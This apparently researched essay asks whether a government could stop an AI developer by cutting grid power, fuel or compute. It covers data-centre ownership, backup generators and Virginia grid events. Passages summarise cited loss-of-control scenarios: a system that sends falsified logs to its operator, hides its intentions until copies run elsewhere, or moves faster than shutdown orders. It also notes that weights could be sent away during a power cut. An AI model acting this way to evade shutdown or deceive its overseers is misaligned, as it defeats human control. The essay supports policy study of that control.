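# Can a government stop an AI developer by cutting off power and computing, and how much physical control do developers keep over their models?

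## The argument that a government could always switch an AI company off

According to the chokepoint argument, companies developing artificial intelligence cannot hold power against a state, because their models run on chips housed in buildings that need electricity. On this view, a government that controls the territory where those buildings stand can shut the models down.

The argument is a response to fears about AI companies' power, which some of the companies share. In January 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, published an essay that ranked AI companies as the next tier of risk after authoritarian governments. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quoted his reasons: the companies "control large datacenters", train the most advanced models, know best how to use them, and in some cases have daily contact with tens or hundreds of millions of people. *The Fight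 Against AI Data Centers Is Important* (2026), published on security technologist Bruce Schneier's blog, Schneier on Security, called the concentration of power and wealth in these firms the greatest existential risk facing society.

### Models, machines and their owners

Here, a developer means the company that trains a model and holds the original copy of it. Training adjusts a very large set of numbers until the model performs well, which occupies very large numbers of chips for weeks or months. The finished numbers, called weights, are stored in a file, and anyone who has that file and suitable chips can run the model. Running a model to get answers or actions from it is called inference, and running one copy takes far fewer chips than training did.

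Training and inference need not happen in the same place, so shutting a training site halts work on the next model but may leave the current one running elsewhere. In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a white paper from Brown University, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) conclude that a finished model can run at many more sites than could have trained it, and that those sites are smaller and harder to spot.

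Several links connect a power plant to a person using a chatbot, and they usually have different owners. A utility or generating company owns the plant. High-voltage lines carry the electricity to a substation, where transformers lower the voltage for local use. A utility or grid company owns the lines and usually the substation. The data centre, a building full of servers with its own cooling and network connections, belongs either to a cloud provider such as Amazon, Microsoft or Google, which rents computing to others, or to a specialist that builds sites and looks for large tenants. Crusoe, one of these specialists, paused a planned data centre in Wyoming after failing to win customers including Google, according to Collins (2026), in *Crusoe said it had “paused” a plan*. The chips generally belong to the cloud provider or to a tenant who has installed machines in someone else's building.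 Telecommunications firms own the cables that lead out of the data centre. The developer owns the model's weights and, in many cases, little else in this chain. Users reach the model directly or through a product that another business has built on it.

Google is an exception because it both develops models and owns data centres. Ownership of power plants is changing too. Axios' *Trump says communities that oppose data centers are "making a mistake"* (2026) reported an August 2026 interview in which President Trump said that data centres are "making their own power plants". In the same interview, Trump promoted a pledge that has AI companies "build, bring, or buy" their own power, in the words of Washington Examiner's *Trump says the US leads the AI race with China*. A company that buys power may still take it through the public grid, but the utility may have no supply to cut off if the company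 builds a plant beside its servers.

### "Just unplug it"

Two US presidents have suggested that people could always stop a dangerous AI. Barack Obama, discussing general AI with *Wired* magazine in 2016, joked that "you just have to have somebody close to the power cord". The Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford, reproduced the exchange. In 2026 Donald Trump said of rogue machines that we "always have something to stop them". Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reported his remark alongside the objection that strong AI systems run across multiple computers, so "there's no single plug to pull". *Can't we just unplug it?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, was prompted by a visit to the British Foreign Office, where that question was one of the main things staff wanted answered.

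All of these people had a runaway machine in mind. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had left OpenAI earlier that year, applied the argument to companies in a June 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Patel suggested that Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, could already order his engineers to find unknown flaws in Windows and break into the president's computer. "They'd be shut down," Aschenbrenner said. Asked what that meant, he said the government wouldn't let them do it. When Patel suggested a scenario in which they could pull off a coup, Aschenbrenner said flatly that they could not, and Patel agreed.

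Neither man mentioned electricity or data centres, and "shut down" could mean arrests as easily as a power cut. Patel had also framed the example as one about large technology companies "right now". Some eleven minutes earlier, Aschenbrenner had said it was "quite plausible" that an AI company with superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) could overthrow the US government. He was confident about Microsoft because the government had "the biggest guns", and he expected superintelligence to put that in doubt. His remarks therefore support the argument for the Microsoft of 2024, but come close to contradicting it for the companies people fear most.

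Other writers have made the point about force more bluntly. The technology analyst Ben Thompson, quoted in Gruber (2026), imagined a private company that developed nuclear weapons and tried to dictate terms to the US military. He wrote that the United States "would absolutely be incentivized to destroy that company". *Questioning Power*, a personal blog post about the same quarrel between Anthropic and the Pentagon, describes the government sending armed men to San Francisco. In that scenario, a court might eventually rule the raid illegal, but a developer paralysed for three years would have dropped out of the race by then.

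### Six premises

Obama, Trump and Aschenbrenner each gave the conclusion without the steps. The argument from "models need electricity" to "no developer can hold power against the state" depends on six assumptions.

1. The models that matter run in few places, and officials can identify them.
2. The state can physically stop those places, by cutting the power or in some other way.
3. Officials can order this lawfully and quickly.
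4. A model stopped there does not carry on elsewhere.
5. The people who hold the authority would use it in time.
6. A developer's power at the moment of conflict depends on its own running models.

If all six hold, a company that defies the state soon loses its models and, with them, whatever made it dangerous. Because the company can foresee this, the threat alone should be enough to make it comply, without officials ever having to cut its power.

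If each of the six premises independently had a 90 per cent chance of holding, all six would hold only about 53 per cent of the time. But the premises are not independent. Colgan and colleagues list four ways in which milder measures against a runaway system could fail. The developer might refuse to act, it might be unable to act, the system might have turned the developer's own monitoring and credentials against it, or people might not agree quickly enough that control is gone. They observe that all four together would be "the situation an adversarial system would try to arrange". A company expecting a fight could similarly prepare with extra sites, its own generators and good lawyers. However, one premise holding can also make another more likely to hold. A government frightened enough to act at once will probably also find the legal authority, or act without it.

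The premises also differ in importance. If the first is false, and the models run in many places or in places nobody has listed, the state must search before it can stop anything. The number of places is an empirical question. *Can't we just unplug it?* treats finding each point of failure and dealing with it as separate tasks. The essay adds that software engineers regard a single point of failure as a devastating criticism of a design. A developer therefore spreads its systems over several sites for ordinary commercial reasons, which makes it harder to switch off even if it never planned to defy the government.

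The second premise fails only if every method of stopping a data centre fails. If a data centre keeps running on backup power after its supply is cut, the state can still disconnect its network or send police into the building. The premise is probably the strongest of the six, at least for sites on the state's own soil, although "pull the plug" may be a poor description of why it is true.

The third premise, on lawful and quick orders, matters less to some people who make the argument than to others. The version with armed men does not require it. But that version is no longer reassuring, since the government would have to break the law to protect the public from a lawless company. It also depends more heavily on the fifth premise, because officials must be willing to break the law as well as to act. If the switch has to work within the law, delay can be as bad as having no authority. Colgan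 and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could lawfully cut the power to an escaped system swiftly, though they allow that people might quickly disregard the legal obstacles in a civilisational emergency.

Without the fourth, a government might have to track down copies of the model after a shutdown, because weights are files that can be copied. Colgan and colleagues limit their analysis to systems that could not quickly re-establish themselves elsewhere, and say in a footnote that "pulling the plug is unlikely to work" if a system can move faster than people can detect it and issue an order. A company is slower but has simpler means, because an employee can place a copy abroad months ahead. The copy would still need chips and electricity, so how much this weakens the argument depends on how much of the original operation the remaining machines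 could support.

If the fifth fails, the government could shut the company down but doesn't. Officials may not notice the danger, or may notice it but decide that a shutdown would do too much damage. *Can't we just unplug it?* points out that systems on which other things depend are hard to remove, partly because people who value what the removal would damage have a reason to resist. The state itself may have such a reason. Programmable Mutter, a newsletter on politics and technology, describes governments that have contracted out so much that they struggle to perform basic functions alone, and notes that this gives the contractors power "whether or not they choose to exercise that power".

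The sixth premise gets the least attention, but its failure would damage the argument most, because the other five could all be true and the shutdown could succeed completely without settling the conflict. Cutting the power removes only some of the advantages Amodei lists for AI companies. It takes away the data centres, halts training and ends daily contact with users, but it doesn't undo the influence the company has already had on those users or remove its expertise. Nor does it take back money the company has earned, software its models have written and installed in other people's systems, or secrets they have found. A company that used its models for two years before the conflict is therefore less vulnerable to a shutdown than one that needs them running on the day.

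### Who is on the other side

Three different conflicts go under the heading of switching AI off, and the six premises fare differently in each.

In one scenario, a company defies the state. The company has offices and bank accounts, and officials can order, fine or arrest its owners, managers and staff. Control Plane's *AI Is Already a National Security Concern* (2026) recounts a mild example: Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance of American citizens or for autonomous weapons. The Pentagon, which held that staying within the law should be enough, designated the company a supply-chain risk and so barred it from government use. Noahpinion's *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?*, by the economics writer Noah Smith, treats the affair as a struggle between a corporation and a nation-state over who holds ultimate power. Anthropic was only refusing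 contract terms, though, and the government responded with a procurement rule rather than by cutting off power. Cutting off electricity is one of many ways to put pressure on people, and seldom the most convenient. People can also resist in ways a program on its own cannot, through lawsuits, lobbyists, customers who would suffer and a public that may take their side.

In another case, nobody controls the system. Colgan and colleagues themselves note that misuse and ordinary system failure "have owners who can be ordered to act", while loss of control may not. They imagine a firm that licenses a model, adapts it for commercial cyber operations and runs it on rented machines. The system breaks into a few hundred organisations and sends the firm falsified logs, so the firm sees nothing wrong. The developer has no operational control over the adapted version. Someone still owns the building and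 could receive an order, but there is nobody to coerce into giving up. *Can we just pull the plug?*, from the online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, objects that companies are slow to switch off systems that earn them revenue, and that a sufficiently capable system would hide its intentions until it had copies running elsewhere.

Most of the careful work on shutdown concerns AI systems that their developers no longer control. Its physical findings also apply to a defiant company, since a generator works equally well for either, and so do many of its legal findings, but its remedies apply less well. *AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, describes the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill that would require developers to keep the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut down their models. This would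 help a developer that wants to regain control of a model, but it wouldn't help a government stop a defiant developer, because that developer would control the shutdown mechanism.

The argument's physical and legal premises may all hold, yet the government may still not switch a company off if the company is allied with the people who run the state, because they don't want to give the order. Patel raised a version of this problem with Aschenbrenner, saying that if the worry is that a private company could stage a coup, "the same capabilities are going to be true of the government project". Aschenbrenner relied on Congress, the courts and a constitutional order that had lasted more than 200 years, and Patel replied that those institutions had almost broken several times. Aschenbrenner also expected any such project to look like a joint venture between cloud providers, AI developers and the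 government. In such a venture, it would be hard to separate the government from the company it was supposed to be able to switch off. Officials could even help their partner by switching off its competitors.

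## How concentrated AI computing is and who owns it

Most of the world's AI computing is in the United States, and five American companies own most of the world's total. That supports the first premise of the chokepoint argument, that the models that matter run in a few places that officials can identify. But to stop one developer, officials also need to know which buildings its models run in, and the leading developers rent much of their capacity from other companies.

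Analysts measure AI computing by electricity or by chips. The electrical measure, IT power, is the most power a site's computing hardware can draw, excluding cooling, in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (GW). The chip measure converts any mix of hardware into an equivalent number of H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. *AI Chip Owners*, by Epoch AI, the research organisation that produces most of the public figures, calculates this for each type of chip by dividing its peak computing speed by the H100's and multiplying by the number of chips. A million Google TPUv7 chips, each about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, therefore count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

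### One country and five owners

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) used public reports to total the performance of about 500 AI supercomputers by country. The dataset covered an estimated 10–20% of world capacity in March 2025, and some companies and sectors report far more than others. The paper nevertheless considered the split between countries broadly representative. Visuals for Humans' *Compute Power by Geography* later mapped 482 clusters from Epoch AI's records, which run to 2025. The United States had 77.6% of their combined performance and China had 10.8%. The distribution was more even before 2020.

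China's largest projects are small by American standards. Huawei's campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 170 MW of IT power and about 81,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. In November 2026, Epoch AI's page *AI data centers* put the campus at 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceXAI's site in Memphis, Tennessee (SpaceXAI was formerly xAI, which SpaceX acquired).

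So the argument that a government can stop an AI developer by cutting off power and computing is much stronger for the US government than for any other. A European government that cut the power to every data centre in its territory would leave most of an American developer's machines running. But even the US doesn't have every American-owned data centre in its territory, because US cloud companies often build abroad. The large foreign sites on Epoch AI's list include two in the Malaysian state of Johor.

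Ownership is also becoming more concentrated. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone holds about a quarter of all AI computing sold since 2022, and Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* attributes around three quarters of Google's holding to chips of its own design. A government would therefore have to deal with only a few companies, and a site owner can shut out a tenant without cutting the power. However, some sites have more than one owner. Outside investors hold part of some of xAI's data centres and will hold part of Meta's upcoming Hyperion site. Other sites serve as collateral for loans, so an order to close a site could also affect investors or lenders.

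### Ninety-nine large sites

The best public survey of individual buildings is Epoch AI's *AI Data Centers*, which combines satellite images, permits and company statements. It covers 99 sites with a total of 15.7 GW of IT power, or 20.4 GW including cooling and other overheads. By comparison, New York City's peak demand is 11 GW. Texas has 15 of the sites, Ohio and Virginia have seven each, and Nebraska and Iowa have four each.

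The five largest sites in the survey are Colossus 2 (1,246 MW), Amazon's campus for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana (1,037 MW), Oracle's site for OpenAI at Abilene, Texas (824 MW), Meta's Prometheus in Ohio (676 MW) and Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta (636 MW). Together they have 4,419 MW, or 28% of the surveyed power. In September 2026, when the survey had 86 sites, Epoch AI estimated that it covered 44% of the world's AI computing. If computing is roughly proportional to power, these five sites hold about an eighth of the world's AI computing.

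That is a high concentration, but the survey leaves out more than half of the world's AI computing. According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, it mostly covers facilities that opened in 2024 or later and will draw roughly 100 MW or more when complete, with a lower threshold outside the United States. Smaller sites are harder to find and can together use a lot of power. Since the missing sites are probably smaller on average, there must be more than a hundred of them.

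Officials closing one "site" might have to visit several buildings, because Epoch AI counts buildings as one data centre if they share a hardware owner or operator and stand near each other, as a rule of thumb less than 10 km apart. The power figures are also estimates, which Epoch AI expects to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. They go out of date quickly. In early November the same ranking had New Carlisle first and Colossus 2 second at 946 MW, but the survey's current figure for Colossus 2 is 300 MW higher. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin should reach 2,263 MW in 2028.

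### A handful of chip factories

AI computing is most concentrated in chip design and manufacturing. Nvidia's chips provide more than 60% of the world's AI computing, and Google's and Amazon's provide much of the rest, according to Epoch AI's *Estimating the costs of AI chip production*. Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window* that a small number of factories make virtually all high-end AI chips, and only a few suppliers provide the specialised memory and lithography machines those factories need. Epoch AI also notes that Nvidia's four or five biggest customers account for about half of its data-centre revenue.

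China has a rival supply chain, but it is small. Even assuming very high output from Huawei, the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* put the company's aggregate computing power at 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Limited memory supply is a large part of the problem. Epoch AI estimates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of usable memory in 2028, it would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's output.

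Concentration in the chip supply chain is little help to a government that needs to stop a developer quickly, because halting deliveries slows the developer's expansion over months but doesn't affect the chips it is already using. Barnett is interested in restraining AI development over the long term, where the supply chain matters more, and he considers new chips considerably easier to track than those already sold.

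### Who runs on whose machines

A developer can use AI computing without owning it. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimated how much computing each of five leading developers was using at the end of 2025. The table lists those estimates with the owners of the machines and some large sites, and includes late-2026 arrangements where Epoch AI gives them.

| Developer | Use in December 2025 (H100-equivalents) | Main owners of its machines | Examples of large sites |
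|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave | Abilene, Texas; Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | Google | Papillion, Nebraska |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | Amazon, Google, SpaceXAI, CoreWeave | New Carlisle, Indiana; Memphis, Tennessee |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | Meta | Prometheus, Ohio |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | SpaceXAI | Memphis, Tennessee |

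OpenAI and Anthropic are the clearest examples of AI developers that rent their computing. Their cloud partners own virtually all of the computing they use, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). OpenAI went from using 0.2 GW at the end of 2023 to 1.9 GW two years later without owning much of it. This was partly because OpenAI looked into financing its own sites and found that lenders offered better terms when a more creditworthy company such as Oracle signed the lease, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI couldn't finance its data centers*. OpenAI and Oracle then agreed to develop 4.5 GW at several US sites as part of Stargate, OpenAI's $500 billion building programme. Stargate had seven US sites under way at the time of Epoch AI's review, *OpenAI Stargate*. The plans keep changing. OpenAI pulled out of an expansion at Abilene, and Lordstown, Ohio, which has one of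 the seven sites, banned future data centres. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to computing for 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget.

Google and Meta own huge numbers of computers and run their AI laboratories in-house, so the developer and the site owner are the same firm. Outsiders can't see how each company divides its computers among its laboratory, advertising systems and paying customers, so Epoch AI's estimate for Google DeepMind ranges from 1.0 million to 2.5 million H100-equivalents. Both companies also rely on outside suppliers. Meta has signed cloud deals with Google and CoreWeave, and Google rents capacity from SpaceX.

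SpaceXAI, by contrast, has started renting out computing. It built the two Colossus sites for its own models, but in May 2026 SpaceX agreed to provide Anthropic with capacity at both. Anthropic is to pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, but either side can end the agreement on 90 days' notice, according to the SpaceX securities filing that Willison (2026) quotes. Anthropic could therefore lose the capacity long before the three-year term ends.

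Anthropic's other commitments are firmer. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports from the company's amended securities filing that it must pay Google at least $121.3 billion, Amazon $110.0 billion and Microsoft $44.9 billion, even if it doesn't use the capacity. A further amendment on November 10 gave total purchase and lease obligations of $900.9 billion, mostly for computing. Of this, $70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months from the end of September, according to *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (EconoTimes, 2026). *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company also plans to set up its own data centres. That would bring more of its operation under the legal control of one company and leave a government fewer outside data-centre owners to pressure.

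### How many sites would have to stop?

Anthropic is a useful example because several of its large sites are publicly known. At New Carlisle, Amazon owns the chips and Anthropic uses them, according to Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle*. Anthropic has rented all of the older Memphis site, which Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* puts at 340 MW. It shares the newer Memphis site with SpaceXAI and the coding-software company Cursor, but Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* doesn't specify how the three divide it. A former coal plant in Barker, New York, will probably run Google chips for Anthropic. Epoch AI's *Anthropic Lake Mariner* lists its capacity as 42 MW in August 2026 and projects 378 MW for early 2027.

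Amazon also has a large campus in Mississippi, with about 200,000 H100-equivalents. Anthropic is probably its only user, though Epoch AI is less sure of this than it is about New Carlisle. Epoch AI puts Amazon's Trainium2 chips at about 754 H100-equivalents per megawatt, so the campus should have roughly 265 MW of power.

| Site | Chip owner | IT power (MW) | Anthropic's use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceXAI | 1,246 | Shared, split unknown |
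| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | 1,037 | Sole or main user |
| Colossus 1, Tennessee | SpaceXAI | 340 | All of it |
| Mississippi campus | Amazon | about 265 | Probably sole user |
| Lake Mariner, New York | AI XPV Platform | 42 | Likely user |

Without Colossus 2, the other four sites have about 1,684 MW. Stopping New Carlisle alone would remove 62% of that. Removing 90% would require also stopping Colossus 1 and Mississippi.

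If all of Colossus 2 served Anthropic, which is an overestimate, the total would rise to 2,930 MW. It would then take two sites to reach half of the total and four to reach 90%, because the largest three hold 89.5%. The unknown split at Memphis hardly matters, because on either assumption one or two sites hold half of the listed capacity and three or four hold 90%.

Anthropic almost certainly uses computing outside these five sites, which weakens the first premise. Epoch AI's figures for the end of 2025 cover both Anthropic's total computing and its main campuses, so they allow a rough check. New Carlisle then had about 470,000 H100-equivalents and Mississippi about 200,000. Together they held 56% of Anthropic's estimated 1.19 million, or between 39% and 80% across Epoch AI's range for the total. The rest included large numbers of Nvidia and Google chips that Anthropic rented from Amazon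 and Google. Officials who shut both campuses would have removed about half of the company's computing, and to remove 90% they would have needed the addresses of sites outside these five.

The same gap probably remains at the end of 2026, so three or four sites is best read as a minimum. Anthropic's largest minimum commitment is to Google, but none of the five sites in the table belongs to Google. *AWS' mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic's Claude* (Albergotti, 2025) also reported a Pennsylvania location for Anthropic's Amazon cluster, which the table omits because no size was available.

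Instead of relying on satellite photographs, a government could ask Amazon and Google, which know where they run each customer's work. Asking before the conflict starts matters because large cloud customers can move work between sites. Even with a full list of sites, a government could not cut the power to one without affecting the other companies that use it. Cutting the power at Colossus 2 to stop Anthropic would also stop SpaceXAI and Cursor, and an ordinary cloud site may have many more tenants.

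### Training, inference and the chips elsewhere

Training needs big sites because the chips in a training run all work on the same set of numbers and must constantly exchange their changes, so developers install them close together with very fast links between them. Inference, or running a trained model, doesn't require this because one copy of the model can answer a question without exchanging data with the others. Barnett says that training a frontier model takes 10,000 or 100,000 chips, while running it takes a single cluster of only a few. He also says that distributed training, which spreads one run over several smaller clusters, could make training less dependent on big sites.

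Inference can be spread across many sites, but much of it still happens in the same giant buildings as training, because that is where the chips are. Albergotti reported that most of the chips in Anthropic's Amazon cluster were doing inference. OpenAI divided its 2025 computing about evenly between inference and research, which includes training. Closing the largest sites would therefore hurt a developer's current service as well as its next model.

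Some inference runs on machines that the developer doesn't direct. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to Anthropic's models through their own clouds, and Epoch AI estimates that serving the models this way used roughly 10% of Anthropic's computing in 2025. The computing that Microsoft uses to serve OpenAI's models may be as large as a quarter of OpenAI's own fleet, and is probably additional to the 1.9 GW that OpenAI reported. A shutdown aimed at the sites a developer rents for itself could miss the copies of its models in these clouds.

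The leading developers also used less than half of the world's working AI computing at the end of 2025, and OpenAI accounted for about 10–15% of it, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*. The rest serves advertising systems, search features and thousands of cloud customers, and nearly all of it could run an AI developer's model.

That remainder is growing fast, even though computing isn't becoming less concentrated. The world's stock of AI computing has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, doubling every seven months. Epoch AI estimates that the capacity of the largest single site has also doubled every seven months since August 2024, so the largest site's share of the total has stayed roughly constant.

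If large, well-known sites held 90% of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI counted worldwide around the start of 2026, about 2 million would be elsewhere. After a year of growth at the same rate (3.3-fold), with the share unchanged, that would be 6.6 million, more than the 6.1 million that all five leading developers were using at the end of 2025. Barnett warns that even if most hardware stays easy to track, the untracked part may become big enough in absolute terms for a large training run.

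Smuggled chips are the hardest to count. Epoch AI leaves them out of its estimates for China, and Barnett notes that investigators may have no formal records to follow. States may also keep AI chips in military data centres and refuse to disclose them. A developer whose sites have been shut down can use this hardware only if a copy of its model is already on it or can be transferred to it.

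## Whether cutting grid power stops a data centre

Cutting grid power would stop some AI data centres at once. Many others would keep running on diesel generators for a day or two, and sites with their own gas plants might not need the grid at all. The chokepoint argument's second premise, that the state can physically stop the places where models run, is therefore weak if the state can only cut grid power. It is much stronger if the state can also cut off fuel and cooling and enter the building, because officials inside can switch off the generators too.

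### What happens when the utility opens the breakers

A utility disconnects a large customer by opening circuit breakers, usually at a substation, and the supply stops in a fraction of a second. Servers can't tolerate even a brief gap, so data centres put an uninterruptible power supply (UPS) between them and the grid. The UPS switches the servers to stored energy almost instantly.

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes reliability standards for the grid, asked data-centre owners about this equipment after an incident in 2024. NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* describes three designs. In a centralised system, each UPS has a bank of batteries and supplies 2 to 5 MW. A decentralised system has many small units of 3 to 4 kW in the server racks. Other sites use a flywheel, a heavy spinning wheel whose momentum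 drives a generator until a diesel engine takes over.

The batteries last only minutes, but a diesel generator usually starts in well under a minute. The site can then run for as long as it has fuel and the generators keep working. Users may not notice the outage. Power Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again*, by Shalin Savalia, an electrical engineer at Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), describes a facility that "keeps computing without dropping a transaction".

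Backup systems can also fail, and AI sites put unusual strain on them. A large group of chips working in step can change its power demand very quickly. These swings make batteries, generators and cooling systems malfunction or wear out early, as Malik reported in *AI's Volatile Power Demand Is Damaging Its Own Data Centers* (2026). A power cut might therefore stop a site whose backup should have kept it running, but a government couldn't count on that.

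### How long the fuel lasts

A gallon of diesel contains about 40 kilowatt-hours of heat, and a large generator turns a little over a third of that into electricity, or about 14 kilowatt-hours. A site drawing 100 MW (100,000 kW) therefore burns about 7,000 gallons an hour, or 336,000 gallons over 48 hours.

The table applies the same rate to other loads and assumes that a road tanker carries 8,000 gallons. The last row is for SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, which has 1,246 MW of IT power. With cooling and other overheads, the total would be about 1,620 MW if those overheads are about average for large AI sites.

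| Load | Diesel per hour (gallons) | Diesel for 48 hours (gallons) | Tankers per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 MW | 350 | 16,800 | 1 |
| 100 MW | 7,000 | 336,000 | 21 |
| 1,000 MW | 70,000 | 3.4 million | 210 |
| 1,620 MW | 113,000 | 5.4 million | 340 |

Data centres commonly store enough fuel to run their backup generators at full load for 24 to 48 hours, and their operators sign contracts with suppliers for deliveries in longer outages. A 100 MW site would need roughly one tanker an hour. A gigawatt site would need one every seven minutes, which would be hard to arrange even with the government's help. A government trying to shut the site down could stop the deliveries by blocking the access road with a few police cars.

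A power cut combined with a fuel blockade should stop a diesel-backed site running at full load within about two days. An operator could hold out longer by switching off most of its machines. A 100 MW site with 336,000 gallons of diesel could run for 40 days if it drew only 5 MW. At the density of Amazon's Trainium2 sites, and allowing for cooling, 5 MW supports about 2,900 H100-equivalents, which is too few to train a frontier model but enough to run many copies of one.

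Even two days may be too long, because the operator still has working machines and, unless someone has cut the network cables, an outside connection. A power cut on its own therefore warns the operator and leaves time to send the model's weights elsewhere.

### Which AI sites have backup

Ordinary cloud data centres nearly always have backup power, because banks, hospitals and shops pay for services that don't stop. Piedmont Environmental Council (2026), a Virginia conservation group that campaigns on data-centre growth, counts more than 13,000 diesel generators with permits at data centres in the state. About 2,000 of them are in a small area between Ashburn and Sterling. The group also describes a site that has its own power plant, made up of eight gas turbines with a capacity of 135 MW, and 51 diesel generators for backup.

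Backup power varies more at sites built mainly for AI. A training run saves its progress at intervals, so it loses only the work done since the last save if the power fails, and the owner may decide that hundreds of generators aren't worth the money. Microsoft said in November 2025 that reliable grid power at Fairwater Atlanta, one of the five largest known AI sites, let it omit on-site generation and UPS systems for its AI chips. Cutting grid power there should stop the chips immediately.

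Amazon's data centres in Mississippi, where Anthropic is probably the only user of a large campus, may be becoming less dependent on the grid. The local utility, Entergy, warned Amazon that it would have to start disconnecting them at peak times to protect other customers' supply, according to The Information's *How Amazon Rewired Its Data Centers After Mississippi Power Warning*. Regular disconnections give a customer a strong commercial reason to make sure it can run without the grid. By the time a government wanted to stop a developer by cutting grid power, doing so might have little effect.

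### Data centres that left the grid and kept running

Northern Virginia, which has the world's highest concentration of data centres, has tested backup power on a large scale at least three times.

At about 7 p.m. on July 10, 2024, a lightning arrester failed on a 230-kilovolt transmission line. Automatic equipment repeatedly tried to reconnect the line, and each attempt caused another fault, for a total of six in 82 seconds. No fault lasted longer than 66 milliseconds, but the voltage nearby fell to between 25% and 40% of normal, and about 1,500 MW of data-centre load moved to backup power. *Data Center Event*, a presentation by a NERC engineer (Bauer, 2025), reports about 60 affected connections across 25 to 30 substations, with individual losses of 2 to 85 MW.

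The data centres' own controls, not utility equipment, disconnected all of that load. NERC traced most of the loss to a setting that counts voltage dips. After a certain number, typically three within a minute, the setting moves the site to backup power and keeps it there until someone reconnects it by hand. About 1,260 MW disconnected at the third dip, 16 seconds after the first, and stayed off the grid for hours.

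On February 17, 2025, roughly 40 data centres in Virginia switched to backup power when a high-voltage line malfunctioned, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in MishTalk's *A New Threat to the Grid*. PJM, which operates the grid in Virginia and much of the surrounding region, estimates the load at about 1,500 MW, while NERC's chief engineer put it at 1,800 MW in a talk reported in Energy Connects' *Data Centers Pose Threat to Electric Grids, US Regulator Says*.

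The event of July 22, 2026 was more than twice as large. Wharton's *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (2026), a presentation to PJM's operating committee, includes preliminary findings from the local utility, Dominion. Badly tightened bolts had apparently caused a connection to overheat, and a conductor pulled loose at 7:56 a.m. Data centres drawing 2,970 MW switched to backup power within half a minute. The drop in demand raised the grid's voltage, and just over a minute later the high voltage caused another 1,099 MW of load to leave the grid. The net transfer was about 3,800 MW. The two largest clusters of data centres in the area draw at most about 6,400 MW between them, so well over half of their load had left the grid. The owners reconnected it within 30 minutes.

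Colgan and colleagues rank disconnection from the grid as the last and least precise of six ways to stop a runaway system. They refer to two recent events in which backup power kept data centres running. Based on NERC's review, the first was most likely in July 2024. The second was probably in July 2026, when PJM had its largest ever transfer to backup power, only three months before their paper, although February 2025 also fits the description. In July 2024 and July 2026 the data centres disconnected themselves while the rest of the grid was working, although the paper says their grid connection "was severed". The difference is small from inside the building, because the same batteries and generators have to take over in either case.

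These events are good evidence that backup power works at many sites simultaneously, including at gigawatt scale. They are weaker evidence about how long a site could last. Running on generators for hours doesn't show that a site could do so for two days, and nobody was trying to block fuel deliveries during these events.

Such transfers are also common. Power Magazine reports that NERC counted two of more than 1,000 MW in 2025 and many above 100 MW. Morgan Lewis' *NERC Alert Moves Data Centers from Emerging Risks to Planning Obligations* (2026) adds that NERC has analysed many sudden losses of demand since 2022, in the eastern US grid and in Texas, that planning studies had not predicted. Federal regulators have ordered NERC to draft the first mandatory standards by the end of 2026. Rules that require data centres to stay connected through brief voltage dips should follow in 2027. These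 rules would reduce accidental disconnections, but a data centre could still switch to its generators if a utility deliberately cut it off.

The Virginia events are evidence that a deliberate shutdown would not bring down the grid by removing too much load. In July 2026 PJM lost nearly 4% of its total load without warning and was back within its normal operating limits in nine minutes. The five largest known AI sites could together draw more than PJM lost that morning, but they are in five different states. Grid operators who knew a shutdown was coming could also reduce generation beforehand and disconnect the sites one at a time.

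Officials rely on data centres' ability to run without the grid. During a heatwave in early July 2026, the US Energy Department told East Coast data centres to use backup generators and leave more power for residents' air conditioning, as Hale reported in *US Energy Dept tells data centers to use backup generators during heatwave* (2026). Dominion's customers set a record for peak demand on July 3. That weekend, dark smoke rose from a Digital Realty data centre in Ashburn as its diesel generators ran, according to EconDash's *Dark smoke rose above a Virginia data center*. Texas has a law on curtailing large users in grid emergencies. These measures make sense for preventing blackouts, but cutting grid power becomes less effective as governments ask data centres to manage without it more often.

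### Power plants beside the servers

A power plant at or near a data centre, known as on-site generation, keeps running when the utility disconnects the site, even if the site also uses the grid for extra or backup power.

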